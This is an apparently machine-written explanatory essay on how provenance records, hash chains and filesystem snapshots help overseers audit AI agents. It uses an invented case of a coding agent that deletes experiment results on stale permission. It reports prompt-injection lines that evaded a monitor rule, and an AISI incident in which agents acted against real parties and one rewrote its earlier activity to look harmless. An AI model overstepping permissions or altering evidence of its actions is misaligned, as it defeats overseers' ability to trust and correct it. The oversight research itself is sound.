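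Influence is also harder to recognise in text than in ordinary software. Security researchers use taint tracking to follow untrusted data through a program as it copies and transforms values. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this method doesn't carry over directly to agents, because a model may paraphrase, summarise or translate what it read, or choose a different tool in response, so that none of the original wording appears in the action. Memory can also carry the influence into an action several sessions later.

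An overseer can have a correct record of what influenced an agent and still not know whether the agent had a good reason to act. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for agents, separates what influenced an output from the evidence that supports it. A false note in memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. In session 21, the agent's note influenced its decision to delete without asking, but the note didn't justify deleting experiment results if the developer had meant only temporary files.

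### One untrusted input marks everything after it

If nobody can tell which inputs mattered, the cautious approach is to assume they all did. Information-flow control does this with labels. Each piece of data has a label for how far the system trusts it and another for how secret it is. Anything computed from several inputs takes the lowest trust and the highest secrecy among them. For trust, the rule is

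trust(output) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

*SPA* (2026), a system for agents that persist across requests, labels a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted, so an attacker can't make an instruction trusted by having the model summarize it. It gives the same label to steps that run only because of something in the email.

But a minimum can only fall as inputs accumulate. *APPA* (2026), another system of this type, proves this property for the label it attaches to a run. Suppose each input has an independent 1 per cent chance of being untrusted. The chance that the context contains at least one untrusted input is 39 per cent after 50 inputs and 99 per cent after 500. By then the label carries almost no information about a particular output, a problem commonly called label creep. Giving a response the labels of everything in the context is sound but possibly too conservative,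 according to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

Persistent memory carries the problem from one session to the next. If the agent had read a web page in session 8 before writing its note, the note would be untrusted. Every later session that loaded the note would start with an untrusted context, and a policy that blocks deletions based on untrusted data would block every deletion in those sessions. Labelling each note separately helps only if the harness can leave the untrusted notes out of the context.

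System designers can keep contexts apart. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines how much administrators can achieve by changing the number of agents, their arrangement and the tools each one handles. With separate contexts, an agent that reads web pages can have a low label without lowering the other agents' labels. This separation is limited because agents have to exchange information to be useful, and the information keeps its label when it passes between them.

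Someone can also raise a label deliberately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement, which lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, and declassification, which lets it release particular secrets. A developer might read the note from session 8, confirm it and endorse it for temporary files only. This adds a human decision to the record, but people who approve many requests may stop reading them carefully.

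A more technical option is to find the few messages that influenced a response and generate the response again from those alone. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that the new response is comparably useful and can have a less restrictive label. This label is easier to justify than one based on a guess about influence, because the model didn't see the other messages the second time. The discarded messages could still influence the new response if they affected the choice of which messages to keep.

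*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call and keeps only their labels. On an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9 per cent of episodes. Under a policy that blocked consequential actions based on untrusted data, none of the 34 attack calls got through. This is a useful improvement, but 34 attacks are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent. The method also doesn't establish whether an input caused an action. Testing that requires running the step again without the input.

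### Good lineage against clean starts

Supporters of provenance can therefore argue that a persistent agent with an unbroken record of where its state came from is easier to audit than a series of fresh agents with poor logs.

Suppose the developer had used 21 fresh virtual machines but kept only the code that each session committed. If session 21 had deleted files from shared storage, an overseer would know the starting image but not what the agent read, which commands it ran or what they returned, and the machine that might have held this evidence would be gone. The sessions could also have influenced one another through the repository, with no record of which session relied on which file. With the persistent laptop and a full provenance log, the overseer could trace the deletion to the note, and the note to the message in session 8. Dependence explosion would leave some doubt about what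 else in session 8 shaped the note, but the overseer would have a short list of sessions to read.

This seems right as a comparison of those two cases, and it shows that a fresh environment does not replace a log. It is a weaker argument against resetting, because a team can log fresh sessions just as carefully, and their graphs will be smaller. The evidence that lineage makes audits easier is also indirect. Most of the experiments measured graph size, and Inam and colleagues consider studies of whether such graphs help human analysts the field's greatest need. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests an AI agent's complete chain of provenance.

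A logging failure can also affect more of the later sessions when the agent keeps state. If the harness doesn't log session 8, the overseer of the persistent agent can't explain the note in session 21 or in any other session that loads it. With fresh sessions, the overseer can still explain the session after an unlogged one, apart from anything it takes from the repository or the outside world.

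## What a provenance record for an AI agent must contain

A log can include every tool call an agent made and still lack the information an overseer needs to judge those calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps by running a rule-checking program over agent sessions that other researchers had recorded for security tests. A typical rule lets an agent delete something only if someone approved the deletion earlier in the session. Most of the sessions came from AgentDojo, in which agents handle banking, email and travel bookings while text planted in their data instructs them to do something else. Five such rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, but also 29.3 per cent of the sessions without an attack (36 of 123).

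On banking tasks, the rules flagged 79.2 per cent of the harmless AgentDojo sessions, mostly because of gaps in the recordings. None of the sessions contains an approval, so a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment. The recordings also lack timestamps, so they can't be used to check any policy that depends on elapsed time. To show what such policies could do, Kekatos and colleagues wrote artificial logs for a rule under which consent to export data expires after 24 hours. The monitor passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. A similar limit might have saved the old experiment results that the developer's coding agent deleted in session 21, since the agent was relying on permission about five weeks old.

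Adding an approval field to AgentDojo wouldn't have helped, because the user writes one message at the start of each session and has no later chance to approve anything. The developer had also told the agent not to ask. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the instructions require agents to ask before changing a booking or an order. The user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change in 52.5 per cent of its 1,980 sessions. An overseer who wants approvals in the record therefore needs an agent that asks for them.

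### Eight places where state moves

Shah and Kathrotia propose a fuller record for long-running agents. They observe that an agent's state also changes between tool calls, such as when the harness shortens the conversation or loads an old note. These actions change what the model sees but don't appear in a log of tool calls. In their design, the harness writes a record whenever it moves information between the working context, the session transcript, persistent memory and the environment. They identify eight such transfers.

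| Transfer | What the harness does | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Puts a tool result into the working context | Its source, its trust and secrecy labels, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Loads instruction files, tool descriptions and stored notes | A hash of each item, and the decision to admit each note |
| Compaction | Replaces older conversation with a summary | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full text |
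| Memory write | Saves a note for later sessions | The passages behind the note, its writer, and the authority it carries |
| Consolidation | Merges or rewrites stored notes | The notes that went in, and those the new version replaces |
| Action | Runs a command or another tool | Arguments, inputs, approval, permission and time |
| Rollback | Returns state to an earlier snapshot | The snapshots restored, and the outside effects that remain |
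| Delegation | Gives a task to a second agent | The task, the permissions passed on, and the result |

A transfer can let in unchecked content, as when an agent saves a note based on a malicious web page. It can lose information in a rewrite, as when a summary omits a limit the user set. It can also restore only part of the state, as when a rollback recovers the files but leaves a bad note in memory. Faults can spread from one transfer to another. For example, a very long tool result may trigger compaction early, the summary may drop a constraint, and a note based on that summary will carry the mistake into later sessions.

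Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found that 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the harness, so the harness would not have stopped the model from breaking them. Their record for context assembly, which reads these files, therefore maps each rule to the control that enforces it, if there is one. An auditor can then see which rules were only instructions to the model.

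### The fields of a record

All eight transfers use the same basic format. Here is a simplified, invented record for the note that the developer's agent wrote in session 8:

```
transfer    memory write, session 8, step 41, with time
previous    hash of the record before this one
actor       model, acting for the developer
approval    none
input       message 17: hash, source "user", trusted, private
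output      note 5: hash, same labels, covers "temporary files"
checks      source present: yes (fixed rule)
            what the note covers: judged by a model
full text   pointers to message 17 and note 5 in a separate store
```

The hashes identify the exact version of each text, so an auditor can tell whether a note the harness loads in session 21 is the one the agent wrote in session 8. The input and output fields connect the records into a graph like the ones provenance researchers build for ordinary software. If there is an approval, its field holds an identifier and a count of how many times the agent has used it, because an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can carry out the same approved payment twice. A rollback record also identifies the cache on the inference server, the computer that runs the model, because that cache may still contain text from the steps the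 rollback was meant to undo.

Most of the checks need no model call. The harness can compare the hash of an instruction file with the expected one, search a summary for file names that appeared in the original, or confirm that a second agent received no permission that the first one lacked. After a rollback, it can check that the identifiers of the snapshot and the cache match. These checks take little compute, and text on a web page cannot change the result of a hash comparison.

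Questions of meaning are harder to check, because only a model or a person can judge whether a reworded constraint still means the same thing, or how much a note permits. A model that makes these judgements reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to mislead it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the user's constraints from trusted messages before any untrusted text enters the context. After compaction, a model checks the summary for each constraint, a fixed rule blocks the summary if any are missing, and the harness saves the model's prompt and answer for later inspection. Often no automatic check can establish whether a note is true. Software tests can verify some claims about code, but most office and web tasks have no equivalent.

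The harness also has to assign the source label itself, because an attacker can forge one in the text. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flags a bank transfer unless the recipient's account has appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, the rule reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless banking sessions, while the share of successful attacks caught fell only from 79.2 to 70 per cent. They then planted one line, formatted like account data, that named the attacker's account. The rule let the transfer through in 94 per cent of the sessions it had previously flagged.

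They fixed this by accepting an account as known only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. On logs without planted lines, the weak and strong rules gave identical results, so a test without an attacker could not have revealed the difference between them. The fix would not stop someone who can forge the lookup or take over the tool that answers it.

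### Session 21 in transfer records

With these records, an overseer investigating the missing experiment results would start with the action record in session 21. It contains the delete command, the directory, the time, the permission setting that let the command run, and an empty approval field. It also lists the action's inputs, including note 5 and the disk-cleaning package's list of unused folders. The context assembly record shows that the harness loaded note 5 at the start of the session, and the note's hash matches the one from session 8, so nobody had edited it since. The memory write record points to message 17, in which the developer complained about having to approve the removal of temporary files.

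The overseer can now see that the developer did ask for fewer confirmations, but only for temporary files, which the transcript of session 21 left unclear. If the record from session 8 had been labelled correctly, a fixed rule could have stopped the deletion, because the note didn't cover the results directory. But if a model had labelled the note "all clean-ups", the rule would have allowed the deletion, and the overseer would discover the mistake only by reading message 17.

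The records are less help in explaining why the package listed that directory as unused because, like a transcript, they don't show what the package read from its settings file. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event that would partly fill this gap: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and trust domain. If the two state fields held the settings file's hash, the record of session 3 would show whether installing the package changed the file. But someone would have to decide beforehand to record this file, and few people would have thought of it.

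### A test with planted faults

To test their design, Shah and Kathrotia built a version of the harness that records all eight transfers and ran 240 multi-step trajectories through it. Half contained no fault but included approved high-privilege actions, compactions and clean rollbacks that a careless checker might flag. The other half contained faults from six families, with 20 trajectories per family: planted instructions with forged sources, constraints lost in compaction, notes that gained authority when merged, approvals reused after a rollback, incomplete rollbacks, and second agents that exceeded their permissions.

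| Record | Faults detected | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard tracing format was OpenTelemetry's for generative AI, which many companies use to monitor software. With this format, as on AgentDojo, the checker flagged legitimate actions because it had no lasting record of approvals. The fixed rules missed only ten faults. In all ten, a summary had lost a constraint by paraphrasing it, and the model checks caught eight of them.

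Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields to see how often the remaining records identified the faulty step. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the figure fell from 98.3 to 48.3 per cent. Removing approvals and cache identifiers reduced it to 65 per cent, and removing the before-and-after comparisons of rewritten text reduced it to 83.3 per cent. If real faults resemble the planted ones, the links between inputs and outputs are therefore the first thing to add to an existing log.

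The same two people chose the faults, designed the fields and wrote the checker, so the result mostly confirms that the fields catch the faults they were designed to catch. The tool-call log detected 20 of the 120 faults, which is the size of one fault family, and a different choice of families would have changed its score. The test used no live agents, which fail in ways nobody planned. There were no false alarms in 120 clean trajectories, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5 per cent. The test does establish that ordinary logs omit the evidence for several known kinds of failure, and that a harness can record it.

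Recording provenance adds little delay and takes little storage. Over 20,000 trials, the median delay was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfer types and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a session with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. Full system logging produces a gigabyte or more each day. These figures exclude the separate store of full text and the model checks, each of which requires another model call. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space, because a screenshot of a changing page can't be fetched again, so the harness has to keep the original. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that these agents need hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers.

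### What three other systems would have recorded

Other developers have built recorders for agents, each for a different kind of investigation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one meant for disputes over a harmful action. For each action, this recorder stores what the model proposed, which safety rules the system applied, whether a person approved, what ran, and what changed. It also stores code versions, hashes of the sources the agent had retrieved, and the identity of any other agent that requested the action. It excludes the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

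The Flight Recorder would document the deletion in session 21 very well. It would record the note from session 8 only if the agent had saved it through a tool call. It would miss a note that the harness wrote in the background, as Codex's harness can. Shah and Kathrotia point out that the Flight Recorder also does not cover compaction or consolidation.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a program for running one agent continuously. The program's strength is its memory, which has ten stores for such things as facts, tasks, past cases and emails. In normal operation the program only adds to these stores, and it finds the current state by replaying all the additions in order. An overseer could stop the replay at an earlier date to see what the agent's memory contained then, and could trace any fact to the cycle of work that created it. A separate log covers every model call, tool run, safety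 decision and delegation. Because the agent's confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days by default, an overseer who wants to know how much weight a fact had in session 21 has to know when the agent read it. The evidence for the design comes from one agent that worked for one person over 23 days, and Brady presents it as an illustration rather than proof.

PROV-AGENT, the provenance model that Souza and colleagues tried out on a metal 3D printer, links an agent's prompts and responses to model settings such as temperature (how much randomness the model uses), the data that other programs produced and the machine each task ran on. This makes it suitable for tracing the consequences of an agent's actions. If later analyses had failed because the experiment results were missing, a PROV-AGENT graph that included those analyses could link the deletion to each failure. However, it has no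 separate category for approvals, so it would be less useful for deciding whether the agent was allowed to delete the results.

### What hash chains and Merkle trees prove

An overseer also needs to know that nobody has altered the records since the harness wrote them. A hash chain gives some assurance, because each record contains the hash of the one before it. If someone edits record 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 41. They can correct the copy, but that changes record 41's hash, so they must also update every later record. The chain doesn't protect the last record, because no later record contains its hash. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, the chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final event.

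A Merkle tree covers a whole batch of records with one hash. The recorder hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four records with hashes h1 to h4, the root is

root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )

where H is the hash function. To prove that record 3 belongs to the batch, the operator gives an auditor the record, h4 and H(h1, h2), from which the auditor can recompute the root. A batch of 1,024 records requires only ten such hashes. The operator can therefore prove that one record is genuine without revealing the others, which may contain customers' data. The Flight Recorder also chains the batches by hashing each root together with the result for the previous batch, so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

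None of this stops an operator who controls the entire log from rewriting it and recomputing every hash, or from keeping two internally consistent versions and showing a different one to each auditor. The usual defence is to publish the hashes somewhere the operator can't change. The Flight Recorder puts them on a public blockchain in batches of 100 events, at an estimated cost per 100,000 events of 2.30 dollars on a cheap secondary network or 6,885 dollars on Ethereum. If the agent produces one event per second, an intruder has up to 100 seconds to alter recent records before the next hash is published. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider the blockchain worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party. For internal audits, they recommend a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten.

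Even an intact hash chain proves only that the records haven't changed since someone published the hash. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no gap in the chain. If the agent starts a background script that deletes files an hour later, the log may contain the start of the script and nothing about the deletion. Someone who has taken over the machine can also write false records from then on, and the recorder will hash them like any others.

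Special hardware can narrow this gap. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and contrasts it with a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. A security chip can similarly measure the software that writes the log and sign the result, so an outsider can check that the software matches the published version. Routing the agent's tool access only through that software also makes it much harder to bypass, but the chip can't detect whether the agent has found another route.

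### Records the agent cannot rewrite

An agent may alter records, a risk people usually associate with operators and intruders. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with internet access deliberately switched on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. One agent proposed malicious code to a public software project. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity on the site to make that activity appear harmless.

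AISI reconstructed the events from transcripts of the runs, using automated scans and expert readers, and found no attempt to attack its own systems. Its published lessons concern internet access, monitoring and test design, but the case also matters for record-keeping. An agent may alter evidence it can reach, so the evidence should be kept where the agent can't change it. Shah and Kathrotia require the audit log and the approvals in force to be kept in a separate store that only the harness can write to. A hash chain is no substitute, because an agent with access to the whole log could recompute the hashes. On the developer's laptop, session transcripts are ordinary files, and an agent that can run commands as the developer could edit them unless the harness limits where the agent can write.

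The incident also shows why an overseer may need records from many runs at once. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but state still passed between runs through a public website. The transcript of a later run could show that the agent had read such a message, but an investigator would need the earlier transcript to learn how the message got there.

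However, AISI first learned of the problem from unusual network traffic, not from the transcripts. Its security team noticed the traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour had begun, and staff reviewed the runs only then. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had introduced live monitoring of tests and tighter internet controls, and was ready to resume most of its testing.

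### How long to keep the records

Investigations often begin long after the event, so how long an operator keeps records can matter as much as what they contain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the companies deploying agents store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other system component by default. They should also keep timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and a log of changes to the model and the surrounding code. After an initial period, they could delete this material unless an investigation requires it. Agents that handle purchases or financial decisions would justify a longer initial period.

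Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record each tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. For example, somebody may have accepted a website's data-collection policy in an earlier browser session. Screenshots from the current session wouldn't show this, although it affects what the website does with the user's data. They acknowledge that complete logs contain private information and take up storage space. At the time they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default, which would make a full investigation difficult.

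The EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires them to record events automatically but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A July 2026 article in The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and would not normally include an agent that tidies a developer's laptop.

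Fixed periods like this suit agents that start afresh, because a session's influence largely ends with the session. But a persistent agent can act on a note for years, so Shah and Kathrotia require the harness to keep the parts of a transcript that contributed to a memory for as long as that memory exists. If a 30-day clean-up had removed message 17, the record from session 8 would still contain its hash, but a hash can't be turned back into text. The overseer would know that a message had led to the note but couldn't learn that the message concerned only temporary files.

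The rule must still apply after the note is rewritten. If the harness merges note 5 into a general profile of the developer and deletes the original, message 17 must stay for as long as the profile does. It should probably stay somewhat longer, because the developer might delete the note on discovering the damage, and an investigator would then want to read the message behind it.

Keeping source text for so long conflicts with privacy, particularly if the user asks the operator to delete it. The operator can then delete the memory as well, which at least avoids leaving a memory whose source nobody can check. Deleting text needn't break the hash chain if, as in the Flight Recorder, the chain contains only hashes and the text is in a separate encrypted store. But the Flight Recorder derives the key for each event from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate an event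 key that has been destroyed. To delete one event, the operator has to re-encrypt any other events in the batch that an auditor may still need to read, then destroy the batch key.

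## The case for snapshots and diffs

Even a careful provenance record would probably have left out the disk-cleaning package's settings file. An overseer who saved snapshots (full copies of the disk) before and after the installation in session 3 could compare them and read the diff, the list of differences between them. The diff would show whether the settings file had changed, because each snapshot includes every file, important or not.

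### Hashing every file

Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford wrote Tripwire, the classic tool of this kind, at Purdue University in 1992 to detect intruders on Unix computers. An administrator first runs it on a machine that seems to be clean. Tripwire hashes the contents of each file on a list and saves the hashes in a database, along with details such as each file's owner and permissions. The administrator then moves the database somewhere an intruder can't alter it, such as a read-only disk. On later runs, Tripwire hashes the files again and reports any additions, deletions or changes.

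Comparing snapshots reveals a change however it came about. Files deleted by a background script will be missing from the next snapshot, even if no log mentions the deletion or someone has wiped the command history.

Tripwire can't show a changed file's earlier contents, because it keeps only the hash. It also depends on a clean starting point. If a machine already had Ken Thompson's doctored compiler when the administrator first ran Tripwire, the compiler would pass every later check. Each software update changes many files legitimately, so the administrator has to approve the changes and save new hashes. An administrator who does this without reading the list of changes will approve any that an intruder made, too.

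### Why snapshots became cheap

A snapshot keeps the old contents as well, so an overseer can read both versions of the settings file. Copy-on-write filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take snapshots every few minutes without copying the whole disk, which would be far too slow. They store each file as a set of blocks. When a program changes a block, the filesystem writes the new version to an unused part of the disk and leaves the old one in place. To take a snapshot, it only has to preserve the current list of block locations. The snapshot and the live disk share every block that hasn't changed, so the snapshot takes up almost no space at first and grows only as later writes replace blocks.

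Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Crab* that a ZFS snapshot took 11.8 milliseconds after a program had modified 100 megabytes, and 13.7 milliseconds after it had created 1,000 small files. The slowest case took 21.8 milliseconds.

A layered filesystem gets a similar result by stacking directories. The lower layers contain the starting image and are read-only, while the top layer receives all changes. If a program edits a file from a lower layer, the filesystem first copies the file to the top layer. If a program deletes one, the filesystem adds a marker to the top layer that hides it. The top layer is therefore already a diff against the starting image.

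Linux's standard layered filesystem fixes its layers at the start, which makes it hard to take snapshots while an agent has files open. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) modifies the filesystem so that it can freeze the top layer and add an empty one above it while the agent keeps running. In the paper's coding tasks, an average step changed only about 0.005 per cent of the file data. At that rate, 1,000 snapshots of a 100-gigabyte disk would add about 5 gigabytes, whereas 1,000 full copies would take up 100 terabytes.

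The old blocks take up space as long as a snapshot refers to them. If the developer's laptop had kept snapshots, the deletion in session 21 would have freed no space until someone removed the snapshots that contained the experiment results. The developer could have recovered the results, but would still have had a full disk.

### What agent systems save

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 agent systems that can save and restore their state. It sorts them by whether they mainly save the framework's own records, the files in the agent's workspace, or the whole machine. LangGraph and CrewAI are toolkits for building agents, Hermes and Cline are finished agents, and E2B provides isolated machines for agents to work on.

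| Scope | System | What it saves | When it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of steps, if the developer has turned saving on |
| Framework | CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | When a task finishes, by default |
| Workspace | Hermes | Project files | Before file edits and recognised destructive commands, if the user has turned saving on |
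| Workspace | Cline | Project files, matched to a point in the task history | After file edits and terminal commands |
| Whole machine | E2B | Files and memory, including running processes | When the developer's program requests it |

Whether a snapshot would contain the missing experiment results depends almost entirely on its scope. A framework snapshot wouldn't contain the results or the settings file. Cline's would contain the results if they were in the project folder, even if the developer's own version control didn't track them. Hermes skips any file over 10 megabytes and by default keeps only the latest 20 snapshots per project, so large result files and the first week's sessions might both be missing. Claude Code's checkpoints are also workspace snapshots, but Wu, Chang and colleagues point out that rewind features of this kind miss files changed by shell commands, and the agent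 used a shell command to delete the directory.

These choices make sense for recovery, which is what the developers had in mind. Inspect, the UK AISI's program for testing models, can likewise save an agent's state every few turns so that a test can resume after a crash. Recent snapshots are enough for a user who wants to undo the last mistake, but an auditor may need one from five weeks ago.

How much a narrow snapshot misses depends on the task. Wu, Chang and colleagues crashed agents at a random point in each task, restored different parts of their state, and replayed the rest. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Code's runs ended correctly 13 per cent of the time with only the conversation restored, and 28 per cent with the conversation and files. On SWE-bench, where another agent fixed bugs in existing code, restoring both was enough every time. Bug fixes leave their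 results in files, while many command-line tasks depend on a server or other process that must still be running.

### Saving running processes

Processes are harder to save than files because their memory changes constantly. Dong and colleagues compared existing methods with their own system, DeltaBox.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Git working copy | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Yes | No |
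| Copying the directory | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Saving and restarting a Docker container | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | No | Yes |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | Yes | Yes |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes | Yes |

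DeltaBox saves a process by making a frozen copy that shares the original's memory until one of them changes it. Restoring from the frozen copy takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. DeltaBox also writes a copy to disk. If it has discarded the frozen copy to save memory, it restores from the disk copy, which takes 9.29 milliseconds. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds but doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the agent is waiting for the model's next reply.

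Dong and colleagues ran the last three systems on their own test, in which an agent repairs code by trying many paths and often backtracking. DeltaBox is fast partly because it covers less than the other two. The only files it saves are those in the task's repository, so a package installed elsewhere on the machine would not appear in its snapshots. It can also delete snapshots that the search will never return to, which is sensible for a search, but an auditor would want the abandoned paths as well.

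### Most turns change nothing

Crab, a system by Wu, Chang and colleagues, avoids some of this work by saving state only when something has changed. It runs on the host computer, outside the agent's machine, and monitors programs' requests to the operating system. After each turn (one model reply and the tool calls that follow it), Crab checks whether any files or processes differ from the last snapshot. Across three combinations of agent and model, 70 to 87 per cent of turns changed nothing that a recovery would need, because agents spend most of their turns reading files, searching and checking results.

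An overseer could use the same information to decide what to read. In 100 Terminal-Bench tasks, Claude Code took 14,335 turns, of which 1,935 changed files or processes. An overseer who read only those turns would read about 19 per task on average, instead of 143.

Command names alone wouldn't have identified those turns. About 60 per cent of the tool calls in one set of recordings were shell commands, and a command that runs a script looks the same whether the script prints a number or deletes a folder. Wu, Chang and colleagues checked Crab's judgements against 2,063 turns they had labelled by hand and found that Crab had missed none of the changes needed for recovery.

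### Snapshots of other people's computers

None of these methods can copy a database on another company's server. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the remote service. When the agent asks to change a database, the proxy saves the affected rows, makes the change, and then records the keys of the rows it touched. It does this in a single transaction, so either all three steps happen or none do. To return to an earlier point, the proxy goes through its log in reverse, restoring old rows and deleting new ones. It rejects any request it couldn't undo.

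The saved rows and keys also amount to a diff of what the agent did to the database, which an overseer could read without help from the company that runs the database. Planarian takes snapshots between tool calls and freezes local processes during each one to keep this record in sync with the local machine. In 50 database tasks, saving state after every request and restoring it added 3 per cent to the total time.

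The prototype handles only SQL databases, and the approach is harder to apply to other systems. Nothing can undo a sent email, and a proxy that blocked all email would make an office agent fairly useless. Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague edits a row after the agent does, restoring the agent's saved version could erase the colleague's work.

### The diff for session 21

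If something had taken a snapshot of the whole laptop before and after every session, the overseer's diffs might include these entries:

```
session 3    added    disk-cleaning package, 212 files
             changed  settings file: line protecting "results" removed
session 8    added    memory note about confirmations
session 21   deleted  "results" directory, 1,480 files
```

In this invented case, the diff for session 3 shows why the package later listed the directory as unused, which neither the transcripts nor the transfer records could show. The overseer can also check sessions 9 to 20 for other missing directories, and compare the latest snapshot with the first to see the laptop's current condition.

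The diff doesn't show who removed the protecting line. The installer may have overwritten the file, or the developer may have edited it that afternoon. Test designers avoid this problem by giving each run its own copy of the environment, where only the agent can change anything. When a developer and an agent share a laptop, their changes end up in the same diff. The diff also doesn't show that the agent read the note in session 21, or what the developer had said in session 8.

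Reading a file normally doesn't change its contents, so an agent could read a list of passwords, send it to a stranger and leave the disk unchanged. A diff shows a sent message only if the snapshot covers where the message ends up, such as the company's chat server.

### A file that exists for forty seconds

A diff also misses anything that appears and disappears between two snapshots. Suppose an agent creates a file, uses it for 40 seconds and deletes it, and the operator takes a snapshot every 600 seconds. If the timing of the file has nothing to do with the timing of the snapshots, then

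chance of catching it = 40 / 600 ≈ 7%

If the agent does this ten times at unrelated moments, the chance of catching at least one of the files is about 50 per cent. To be sure of catching any given file, the operator would need a snapshot every 40 seconds, or 15 times as many.

If snapshots use few resources, the operator could take one after every turn instead. In one set of Crab's recordings, the median turn lasted 3.34 seconds, so a file that existed for 40 seconds would usually appear in at least one snapshot. But a script can create, use and delete a file within a single command, before the operator takes the next snapshot.

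*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) includes similar cases in its tests of agents in shared workspaces. In some tests, a hostile background program replaces a file the agent is likely to read again, waits for the agent to act on the replacement, and then restores the original. Snapshots from before and after would show the harm if it left a trace in the workspace, but they would not show the replacement file that caused it.

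Crab is designed to ignore short-lived files, since they aren't needed to resume a task. Its tracker still flagged 34 turns with no net change to the files, because it sometimes reports a file that a program has written and then deleted. Wu, Chang and colleagues reasonably count these as false alarms, but an overseer looking for hidden activity might want to start with them. Crab's monitor detects individual file operations before reducing them to a net change, so a version for auditors could keep a record of them. That version would be a log as well as a snapshot system, and would need as much storage as a log.

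### Grading agents by what they changed

Designers of agent tests have begun to grade agents with diffs. For *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built working copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and wrote 224 tasks for them. In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy, read the other, and tag it if it mentions Argentina. The grader copies the service's database before and after the run and lists every row the agent added, deleted or changed.

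Each task comes with a list of required changes and a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. An agent that makes any other change fails the task. For example, an agent that handles both copies of the Argentina file correctly but also renames a folder scores zero. The customer-service test τ-bench compares the final database with the intended one, but Pysklo and colleagues argue that this comparison can miss changes to unrelated data.

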